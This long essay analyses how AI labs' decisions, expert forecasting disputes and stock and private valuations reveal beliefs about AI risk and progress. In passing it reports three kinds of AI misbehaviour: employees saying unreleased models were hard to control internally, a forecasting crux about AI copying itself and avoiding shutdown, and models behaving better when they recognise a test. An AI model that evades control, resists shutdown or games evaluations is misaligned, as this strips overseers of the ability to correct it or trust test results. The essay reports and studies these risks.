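Anthropic's latest delay bears more directly on that risk. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, mainly to protect them from theft and improve their alignment (how well they hold to the values and goals their developers intend). He called this "very substantial", given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He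 said no security incident had prompted it.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models.

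At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the delay costs roughly $1.6 billion, eight times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic may still earn some of that later. The delay may also free chips while Anthropic is paying high prices for short-term compute, and better security protects its trade secrets. But the cost is probably still large, and the safety policy did not clearly require the delay. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, but with rivals only months behind, neither of the appendix's conditions for a delay seems to have applied.

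The delay and the military dispute are hard to explain if Anthropic's managers see no serious danger from AI. If Amodei is sincere when he writes that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, its decision to keep training shows that they have not reached that conclusion. But Anthropic's conduct fits managers who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent about as well as managers who put it at 40 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work will make AI turn out well.

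### OpenAI and the models that labs keep to themselves

In his essay, OpenAI's Pachocki argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He says OpenAI aims its research at AI that improves itself because he thinks this is the only way to remain at the frontier. But he does not think greatly speeding up AI research is the right choice for the field as a whole, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He considers the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly to be that people will need them to defend against other AI.

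OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the company will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", which is less conditional than Anthropic's promise in June, but he names no test that would trigger it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes his conclusion as odd coming from the head of research at the company shipping fastest. His conclusion and OpenAI's pace are consistent if he thinks OpenAI can't slow the field by itself, so its releases are weak evidence of how dangerous he expects AI to be.

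Some employees want their companies to go further. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many staff no longer believed they could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees risk their jobs by talking to a reporter, which suggests they are sincere, but the most worried people are also the most likely to talk.

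OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Anthropic's point affects what we can infer when a lab withholds a model. In June the company's Mythos model was available only to a small number of vetted organisations because of its hacking abilities, according to TechCentral.ie. A lab that withholds a model gives up sales, but it can still use the model to build the next one, and rivals can't study or copy it. For a company that plans to automate AI research, these advantages may be worth more than the lost sales. Withholding a model from customers is therefore good evidence that a lab fears misuse by outsiders, but to show that it fears losing control of the model, the lab would have to restrict its own use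 as well. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small restriction of this kind.

### Safe Superintelligence's refusal to sell

Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is giving up all revenue for now. When it launched in 2024, its founders said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that this would shield their work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Their plan shows that they don't think early sales are worth the distraction, but they could still believe that superintelligence is fairly safe to build. A well-funded research company might make the same choice for purely scientific reasons.

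It is also unclear whether the plan is safer. Releasing AI gradually lets companies find faults while the systems are still weak, and gives everyone else time to adapt. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI in stages, and that the company might change its plan. If the company does start selling early, it could be because it needs money, or because Sutskever now thinks the old plan was more dangerous.

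### Models that nobody can recall

DeepSeek and several other companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Because the developer can't take the weights back, it gives up what economists call a real option, in this case the right to change its mind later.

Suppose a release brings benefits worth 100 if the model proves harmless. If it proves dangerous, it does 200 of harm when the developer can withdraw it quickly and 3,000 when nobody can. A developer that counts all of this should release a model it controls if it puts the chance of danger below 33 percent, but should publish the weights only if the chance is below about 3 percent. Open release is therefore strong evidence of a low estimate of danger, provided that the developer cares about harm to others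 and doesn't expect someone else to publish a similar model anyway. (Bond yields may show what investors think about extinction and open-weight releases, but not what the developers think.)

Developers who release their models openly mostly give other reasons for doing so. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that openness earned respect and attracted talented people, and that keeping a model secret gave only a temporary advantage. Mark Zuckerberg argued the same year that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them, and that spreading AI widely would stop a few companies from controlling it. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. The two views are consistent if he thought more capable models were more dangerous.

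OpenAI postponed publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in the summer of 2025, and Sam Altman explained that they couldn't be pulled back once they were out. Before the release in August, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and it still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. OpenAI therefore doesn't believe that all open release is too dangerous, but we can infer little from this about its view of its strongest models, whose weights it keeps secret.

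## Which disagreements can be settled, and by what evidence

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, its researchers answered one question about the danger by trying to make the larger model dangerous and measuring how far they got. Few disputes between AI companies are as easy to test. A *resolvable disagreement* is one in which both sides can name, in advance, an observation that would move them towards each other. Whether they can depends largely on what they disagree about.

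### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about words. In December 2025 David Cahn wrote in Sequoia's *AI in 2026* that Silicon Valley now expected AGI in the 2030s at the earliest. His colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang wrote another Sequoia essay, called *2026: This is AGI*. Both essays can be right if the writers mean different things by AGI. Replacing the word with a description would show whether they still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one such description: AI on sale to the public that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

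Other disagreements are about a quantity. Michael Burry and the hyperscalers disagree about how many years an AI chip can earn money. They could agree on how to measure this, and the answer will become clear as the chips age.

People can also accept all the same measurements and still disagree about how the world works. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. If a lab reports that agents now write most of its code, the forecasters see a step towards runaway progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect some other part of the work to hold research back.

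Finally, people can disagree about values, and no measurement of AI will settle that. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent may differ over whether to build the AI because one cares more about the diseases it might cure. People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about the odds. One sceptic in a study of AI risk wrote that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25 percent chance. Anyone who agrees has little practical reason to argue over which number is right.

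Most disputes involve both predictions and value judgments. When Amodei and Patel argued over how much compute Anthropic should buy, they disagreed partly about future revenue and partly about how bad it would be for Anthropic to go bankrupt.

### Why informed people can keep disagreeing

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if two conditions hold, even if they have seen quite different evidence. The first is that they have the same *priors*, the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. The second is that their current probabilities are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

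In his example, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. The other sees tails and puts it at one third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may need to exchange numbers several times, but they will keep revising until their numbers match.

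Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and a bet wins on 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is below 3, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The machine picks 1. Ann thinks the bet has a one-half chance of winning, while Bob, who can rule out only 4, thinks it has a one-third chance. Each can work out the other's estimate. Now suppose Bob announces his. If the number were 3, Ann would then know that the bet had lost, and she would change her estimate. She stays at one half, so Bob rules out 3 and agrees with her.

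The theorem therefore requires people to believe one another. An investor who hears a lab's chief executive predict trillions in revenue has to wonder whether he means it, so the prediction changes her view less than it would if she trusted him. Better disclosure can fix that problem, but not a difference in priors.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have personal tastes but seldom personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both from choices. His main argument against common priors, quoted in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, starts from Aumann's result that if everyone had the same priors, reasonable people would never disagree in public. Reasonable people disagree in public all the time, so Morris argues that an assumption that rules this out "is surely going to fail to explain important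 features of the world".

People with different priors can still disagree after seeing all the same evidence. Suppose one person starts 80 percent sure that AI will transform the economy within ten years, and another starts at 5 percent. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four. The first person's odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94 percent, and the second's rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or 17 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 75 percentage points to 77. Comparing their estimates doesn't help, because both have already seen the same evidence.

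Four more independent results of the same strength would put both above 98 percent, as long as both agree on how strong each result is. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a tiny doubt about what the evidence means can keep people disagreeing, however much of it they see. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a secret weapons programme, they write, but residue at every site suggests faulty instruments. Similarly, an AI that does superbly on every benchmark may persuade one person that it is very capable and another that the benchmarks are bad.

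Hanson (2006) challenges the idea that different priors justify disagreement, arguing that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same ones. If a founder realised that he was optimistic mainly because he had grown up among optimists, he would have reason to trust his optimism less. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson suspect that much disagreement comes from each person's built-in assumption that he reasons better than others, which is plausible for people who start AI companies. But Lederman shows that Aumann's proof also needs several unstated assumptions, such as common knowledge of how each person revises beliefs, and that people with the same priors can keep disagreeing if any of them fails. So a long-running public dispute doesn't prove that someone is unreasonable.

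### What makes a question useful

A question is useful for settling a dispute if the two sides predict different answers, both accept the measure, the question has a date, and the answer comes before the money is spent.

A test can be expected to narrow a disagreement, on average, only if the two sides predict different results. Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent, and both think a planned test has an even chance of finding dangerous behaviour. If it finds some, the researcher moves to 30 percent and the sceptic to 1.5. If it doesn't, they move to 10 and 0.5. The gap of 19 points is equally likely to widen to 28.5 or narrow to 9.5, so on average it stays at 19. The average gap stays the same whenever both sides give the result the same odds, because people can't expect their beliefs to change, on average, in either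 direction.

Now suppose the researcher is 90 percent sure that the test will find dangerous behaviour and the sceptic is 90 percent sure that it won't. If the test finds it, the researcher's estimate rises only to 21 percent and the sceptic's to 5.5, leaving a gap of 15.5 points. If it doesn't, their estimates fall to 11 and 0.5 percent, leaving a gap of 10.5 points. The gap narrows in both cases, and the person who was surprised moves further.

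The table suggests an observation for each of eight disputes. The dates are rough and assume that companies or outside testers publish the results.

| Dispute | Observation | Likely date | What could confuse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is more training compute still worth its cost? | What customers pay for two models made the same way, one with ten times the compute | Late 2027 | The larger model also gets better data or algorithms |
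| Can agents work alone for days? | Share of week-long jobs in ordinary companies that agents finish without correction | End of 2027 | Companies pick easy jobs, or staff quietly fix mistakes |
| Will customers fill the data centres? | Share of capacity in paid use during 2028 | Early 2029 | Customers pay for capacity they don't use, or suppliers finance their own customers |
| How long do AI chips earn money? | Rent minus running costs for chips bought in 2023, at six years old | 2029 | A shortage keeps old chips busy |
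| Who keeps the profit from AI? | Profits of labs, cloud companies and application sellers in 2027 | Spring 2028 | Companies own stakes in each other and treat training costs differently |
| Do robots need world models? | Success at unfamiliar household tasks after equal practice, with and without a world model | 2028 | Companies combine the methods or show only their best runs |
| Will automated AI research keep speeding up progress? | Yearly gains in capability at a lab whose research compute stays level | End of 2027 | No leading lab is likely to keep its compute level |
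| Can tests detect dangerous behaviour? | Share of deliberately planted faults that outside testers find | 2027 | Models behave better when they recognise a test, or natural faults are harder to find |

The answers about chips and data-centre use will come too late to affect the roughly $1 trillion the hyperscalers are likely to spend in 2027, but they can still affect what the companies buy to replace today's chips. The hyperscalers already know how much of their capacity customers are using, so outsiders could find out much sooner if the companies had to disclose it.

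The question about data centres concerns paid use because experts who disagree about AI may agree on how much companies will build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected very large data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Some forecasters attributed the rapid building to a bubble, while others thought that agents would greatly increase companies' revenue. If capacity does reach 92 gigawatts in 2030, both groups will have forecast it correctly without settling their disagreement.

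### An eight-week argument about AI risk

The institute tried to settle a much harder disagreement in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The worried group were specialists suggested by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement, so they didn't represent AI experts in general.

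For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Most of these questions would have answers by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

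The median estimate in the worried group fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups' estimates stayed so far apart.

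The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5 percent. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of capability were weak cruxes, so the revenue figures and benchmark scores that investors follow would have done little to settle this argument.

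Much of the dispute was about how the world works. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

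The study is small, and it dates from just weeks after GPT-4's release, so the participants might choose different cruxes now. But its outcome isn't unusual for this kind of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their academic opponents. About 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

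Past accuracy doesn't yet show which side to trust. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on them.

### Forecasts that events overtook

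Since 2025 the institute has also run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Some of the panel's forecasts have been far too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. It solved only five of the 15 problems, so a few lucky answers could have made a large difference.

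In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, then 1.5 hours, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

Events also seem to have brought the experts and superforecasters closer together. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved in nine months, while the public's forecast hardly changed.

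Even this panel has trouble agreeing on a measure for AGI. It asks when most of its own members will agree that AGI exists, which gives the question a clear answer but makes it partly a forecast of other people's opinions. Readers can easily mistake that for a forecast of what AI will do. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a reader objected to how it had presented a similar question.

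### Opponents who agree about the near future

In July 2025, people from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat the best people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches the best people at virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

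Both camps expect much the same benchmark results and revenue over the next few years, so these will do little to settle the dispute. Chips bought in 2026 have to earn back their cost by the early 2030s, so buyers may have to decide whether to invest long before they know which camp is right.

The statement contains one promising crux. Narayanan and Kapoor think real-world bottlenecks would stop self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent, but they say their thesis as a whole is more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and the pace of progress after that should change the views of at least one camp.

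Opposing camps can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029, but mathematical results from 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious.

### Cahn's year of delays

A dated forecast can still be hard to score. In his December 2025 essay, Cahn predicted that 2026 would be the "Year of Delays" for both data centres and AGI, while the number of people using AI kept growing. An AI data centre takes about two years to build, so many projects announced in 2024 were due in 2026. Cahn expected shortages of generators, cooling equipment and skilled workers. He also noted that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, had increased its revenue by 50 percent since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10 percent.

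Microsoft cut its spending guidance in October because of late deliveries of capacity, which fits Cahn's forecast that "many" data centres would fall behind. But he didn't say how many, so one company's delays can't settle whether he was right. Rapid growth in capex doesn't refute him either, because a company can pay for chips before it has anywhere to put them. Cahn named a better sign, hyperscalers storing new chips in warehouses, but outsiders would struggle to check it. A casual reader of Alphabet's accounts, for example, could mistake its 2026 stockpile of chip systems for a sign of delay, when the systems were for sale to customers.

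Judging by Anthropic's revenue, Cahn was right that people would use AI much more. He did worse at predicting opinions about AGI. He expected the rest of the world to follow Silicon Valley in pushing back its AGI timelines, but LEAP's experts and superforecasters came to expect a larger impact from AI by 2040, and lab leaders spent much of the year discussing whether to slow down. His claim that AGI will not arrive before the 2030s is still open, and no one can score it until he defines AGI.

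### What ARC-AGI-3 settled

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar games, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A prediction in March that AI would take years to learn such games would have been proved wrong within eight months.

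The result did much less to settle the disputes that affect companies' spending. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores makes it unclear how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the engineers who adapted the setup.

Neither camp had much reason to change its mind. Their joint statement had listed ARC-AGI-3 as a test AI might master by 2027 or 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that high benchmark scores would not mean AI could easily take over the corresponding jobs. The *AI 2027* camp agrees that scores overstate usefulness, but thinks the gap is smaller. The argument has therefore moved from games to whether AI can learn unfamiliar work.

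A company could test that by giving an agent and a new employee the same in-house software, which neither had seen before, and comparing how long each took to become useful and at what cost. The trial would take months, and the two camps should give different odds on the result if they disagree about usefulness as much as they say.

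## How share prices and private valuations combine rival forecasts

Tests like these take months or years, but shares trade every day, and investors who think a company's plans are foolish can sell. A share price can therefore serve as a summary of rival forecasts, though how good a summary depends on who can trade and what else the price reflects.

### Scattered knowledge and the cost of collecting it

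The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single person has the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up and factories use less of it, although most of their managers never hear about the mine.

Hayek was writing about goods, but his argument also applies to shares. A contractor may know that a data centre will open late, and an office manager may know that her firm hardly uses its AI subscriptions. If investors talk to enough such people and trade on what they learn, Amazon's share price will reflect more facts than any one investor knows.

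Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed the limit of this idea in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose an investor can pay $5 million for research into how busy the data centres are. If the share price already reflects everything the research would tell her, she can't earn the money back, so she won't buy the research. But if nobody buys it, the price can't reflect it. Prices must therefore be wrong often enough for investors to earn back what they spend on research. Published earnings cost almost nothing to read, so they should affect prices within minutes. It is much harder to find out what a lab's unreleased models can do, and the law generally stops insiders from trading on that information.

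### When pessimists can't bet against a company

Investors who think a share is overpriced can *short* it, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Edward Miller's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) examines what happens when they can't.

Suppose a company has one share, and five investors value it at 50, 80, 110, 140 and 170. The most optimistic investor will buy it for between 140 and 170, because the second most optimistic would outbid any offer below 140. The average valuation is only 110. If the investors disagree more, and value the share at 20, 65, 110, 155 and 200, the average is still 110, but the price rises to between 155 and 200. An outsider might take the higher price as good news about the company, when the only change is that the investors disagree more.

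Suppose instead that pessimists can short, so each investor buys one share if the price is below her valuation, and borrows and sells one if it is above. In the first case the price settles between 80 and 110, where three investors want to own a share and two want to short one. In the second it settles between 65 and 110, so more disagreement no longer pushes the price up.

Michael Harrison and David Kreps added resale in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (1978). For example, an AI lab might have two large groups of investors, one that judges labs by benchmark scores and one that judges them by sales. Next year the lab will do well on one measure and badly on the other, and everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Each group will value a share at 140 if its measure looks good and at 60 if it doesn't, so an investor who had to keep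 the share would pay 100 today. But an investor who can sell next year will always find a group willing to pay 140. Competition between buyers pushes today's price up to 140 (ignoring interest), although nobody thinks the lab's earnings justify more than 100.

José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong explained in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003) why investors' views might keep crossing in this way. Each group of investors trusts its own information too much, so new information changes their views by different amounts. The model predicts that overpricing comes with heavy trading, which gives outsiders something to check, unlike a bare accusation that a share is "in a bubble".

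### Private funding rounds

Shorting a large listed company such as Alphabet is fairly easy, though it can be ruinous if the price rises for years before it falls. Shorting is normally impossible in a private funding round because the company chooses its investors and nobody lends out its shares, so a sceptic can only decline to take part. AMI Labs needed only a few believers to obtain its $3.5 billion valuation, however many other funds thought the company was worth nothing. Early investors also expect to sell in a later round or a stock-market listing, so they have reason to care what future optimists will pay.

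A private company's headline valuation often exceeds what even optimistic investors think the company is worth. Suppose a fund pays 100 for a tenth of a company, with the right to get its 100 back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The press will report a valuation of 1,000. But if a buyer later pays 500 for the company, the fund gets 100, while a tenth of the ordinary shares would bring in less than 50. So part of what the fund paid was for that protection. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev estimated that the reported valuations of 135 American start-ups, each above $1 billion, averaged 48 percent above fair value.

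A large jump in a private valuation can have a sound basis. Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion during the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026). That is an increase of 157 percent, and Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the same quarter. Investors were paying about 19 times annualised revenue both before and after, so revenue growth can explain most of the increase without any new optimism. This doesn't show that 19 was a sensible multiple, and sceptics have only been able to bet against Anthropic since it listed in November.

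### What one price hides

Suppose a company is worth 1,000 to investors who care only about the average result. It could have a 50 percent chance of being worth 2,000 or a 10 percent chance of being worth 10,000, and be worth nothing otherwise. In the first case investors expect a good business, while in the second they are paying for a small chance of something like transformative AI. The same ambiguity applies to investors in AMI Labs, who might have had either a 37 percent or a 3.7 percent chance of success in mind.

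Options can separate the two cases. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a set date. The right to buy this company for 3,000 is worthless in the first case, because the company never exceeds 2,000. In the second it is worth 10 percent of 7,000, or 700. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in *Prices of State-Contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices* (1978) how to derive probabilities for a whole range of outcomes from option prices. An investor who buys the right to purchase at 3,000 and sells the right to purchase at 3,001 receives 1 if the company ends up above 3,001. If that pair of trades costs 0.1, the market is pricing that outcome as if it had a 10 percent chance.

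Option prices can overstate how likely buyers think a crash is, because people pay extra for money that arrives when they need it most. Buyers who think the chance of a crash is 10 percent may pay a price that implies 15 percent. Most listed options also expire within about three years, too soon for bets on the 2030s, and private labs have no listed options.

A *credit spread* is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government, and it partly reflects the risk of default. If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, a spread of three percentage points would compensate them for a 5 percent chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because lenders also want a reward for bearing risk and for holding bonds that are hard to sell. The spread doesn't measure how large a success might be, because a lender who is owed 100 gets 100 whether the company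 is worth 2,000 or 10,000.

Prediction markets address the question most directly, because they trade contracts that pay $1 if a defined event happens. Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) that if traders stake fixed budgets and care only about expected profit, a price of 30 cents, which people usually read as a 30 percent chance, is compatible with an average belief anywhere from 9 to 51 percent. The price depends on how much money is on each side, and a trader who is nearly sure may bet no more than one who is barely convinced. The markets are also often small, and few people want to tie up money until 2035 to correct a slightly wrong price.

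### Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, about 17 percent, after DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model. BÖRSE ONLINE reported in October 2026 that no company had ever lost more in a day. The obvious explanation is that investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Apple's and Meta's shares rose that day, which fits this explanation because companies that use AI gain if AI becomes cheaper.

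The fall doesn't show how much investors changed their minds. If they had previously ignored the risk of a glut, and thought that one would halve Nvidia's value, the drop implies that they now put the chance of a glut at about 34 percent. If they thought a glut would cut its value by four fifths, the figure is 21 percent. The fall also came a month after DeepSeek published the $5.6 million training cost of an earlier model, which is odd if prices absorb public information quickly. The new model was better, but the delay suggests that many investors had not been paying attention.

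The glut has not come. Wang and Chen cite revenue of $81.6 billion for Nvidia's quarter to April 2026, about twice the figure for the quarter when the shares crashed. Cheaper AI seems to have led customers to use much more of it. ARPU's newsletter article *The Moving Finish Line of AI CapEx* notes that Morgan Stanley makes the same argument about the newer Chinese models. The $589 billion fall was a poor guide to the next 15 months, though one good outcome doesn't prove that it was foolish to worry.

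### Do investors reward restraint?

Alphabet and Microsoft reported results within days of each other in July 2026 and on the same evening in October. ARPU called the July reports "a perfect A/B test in market psychology". Alphabet raised its spending forecast and its shares fell, while Microsoft kept its plans and gained about $450 billion in market value, the largest one-day gain of any company in history, according to 华尔街见闻's *微软市值单日大增4500亿美元，创个股历史之最*. After the October results, Jochen Stanzl, an analyst at Consorsbank quoted by BÖRSE ONLINE, concluded that investors reward spending discipline and punish investment that cash flow doesn't cover.

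| | Alphabet, July | Microsoft, July | Alphabet, October | Microsoft, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue growth over a year | 82% | 43% | 103% | 48% |
| 2026 capex guidance | Raised, to as much as $205 billion | Plans unchanged, $175 billion after accounting changes | Unchanged | Cut to $170 billion |
| Free cash flow in the quarter | −$5.9 billion | Positive | −$9.1 billion | Positive |
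| Share price after the results | −6% | +16% | −12.6% | −0.2% |

The July figures fit the claim that investors reward restraint, but the October figures fit it badly. Alphabet and Microsoft both had more restrained spending plans in October than in July, and both companies' shares did worse. Alphabet left its 2026 spending guidance unchanged, and its shares fell twice as far as they had in July, when it raised that guidance. Microsoft cut its guidance, and its shares fell slightly.

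Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent in after-hours trading in October, as Wheatley (2026) noted in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, but they lost that gain by the end of the next day. Because of the initial rise, many reports said the two companies had moved in opposite directions that month as well. Microsoft did beat the Nasdaq index, which fell 1.4 percent. But investors had also learned that it was borrowing billions in the bond market, and its low capex was the result of late deliveries, which are not a sign of discipline.

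Microsoft's July gain also had several possible causes. Its revenue and Azure's growth both beat forecasts. Its shares had fallen 19 percent since January, partly because investors feared that AI agents would hurt software companies and that Microsoft depended too much on OpenAI, so there was a lot of pessimism to reverse. Gerut (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008* that a new disclosure about OpenAI brought some relief on the second worry. Microsoft was also still spending heavily. SiliconANGLE reports that it spent $41 billion on capex and leases that quarter, up 69 percent from a year earlier. The headline spending forecast looked lower because of two accounting changes, one of which was greater use of leases that don't count as capex.

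Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quotes the portfolio manager David Wagner on Alphabet's October report. Wagner thought that the cloud business had done its job and that "the problem is everything else". Search revenue grew 12 percent, down from 17 percent the quarter before and below the 15 percent analysts expected. Earnings were $2.12 a share against forecasts of $3.02, and a paper loss on Alphabet's stake in SpaceX explains only 55 cents of the shortfall. Even the cloud business may have disappointed some people. According to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026), it beat the published forecasts, but large investors had been hoping for growth above 115 percent. Share prices respond to the difference between results and expectations, so they can fall even when a business doubles its revenue.

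Capex for 2026 alone is too small to explain the fall. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of value, but it plans to spend at most $205 billion that year. Even if investors expected all of that spending to be wasted, it would explain less than half the loss. To explain the rest, they would also have to expect Alphabet to waste a good part of its later budgets.

A change in investors' expectations for search could more easily explain a 12.6 percent fall in Alphabet's shares. If search revenue grows by 12 percent a year instead of 15, it will be about 12 percent lower than expected after five years. Search brings in half of Alphabet's revenue and probably more than half of its profit, so this could account for much of the fall.

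Investors who expected little from AI and investors who expected a great deal both had reason to sell Alphabet. Some worried that AI would earn too little to pay for the data centres. Others, as MarketWatch reports, worried that ChatGPT and Meta's Muse would take over searches, or that agents would do people's shopping without looking at advertisements. On the same day the software company ServiceNow had its largest percentage fall on record, which Dow Jones' *Tech Down as Alphabet Slides* (2026) links to investors' fear of competition from AI agents. That fear depends on expecting agents to be capable, so the two falls cannot both be read as doubt about AI.

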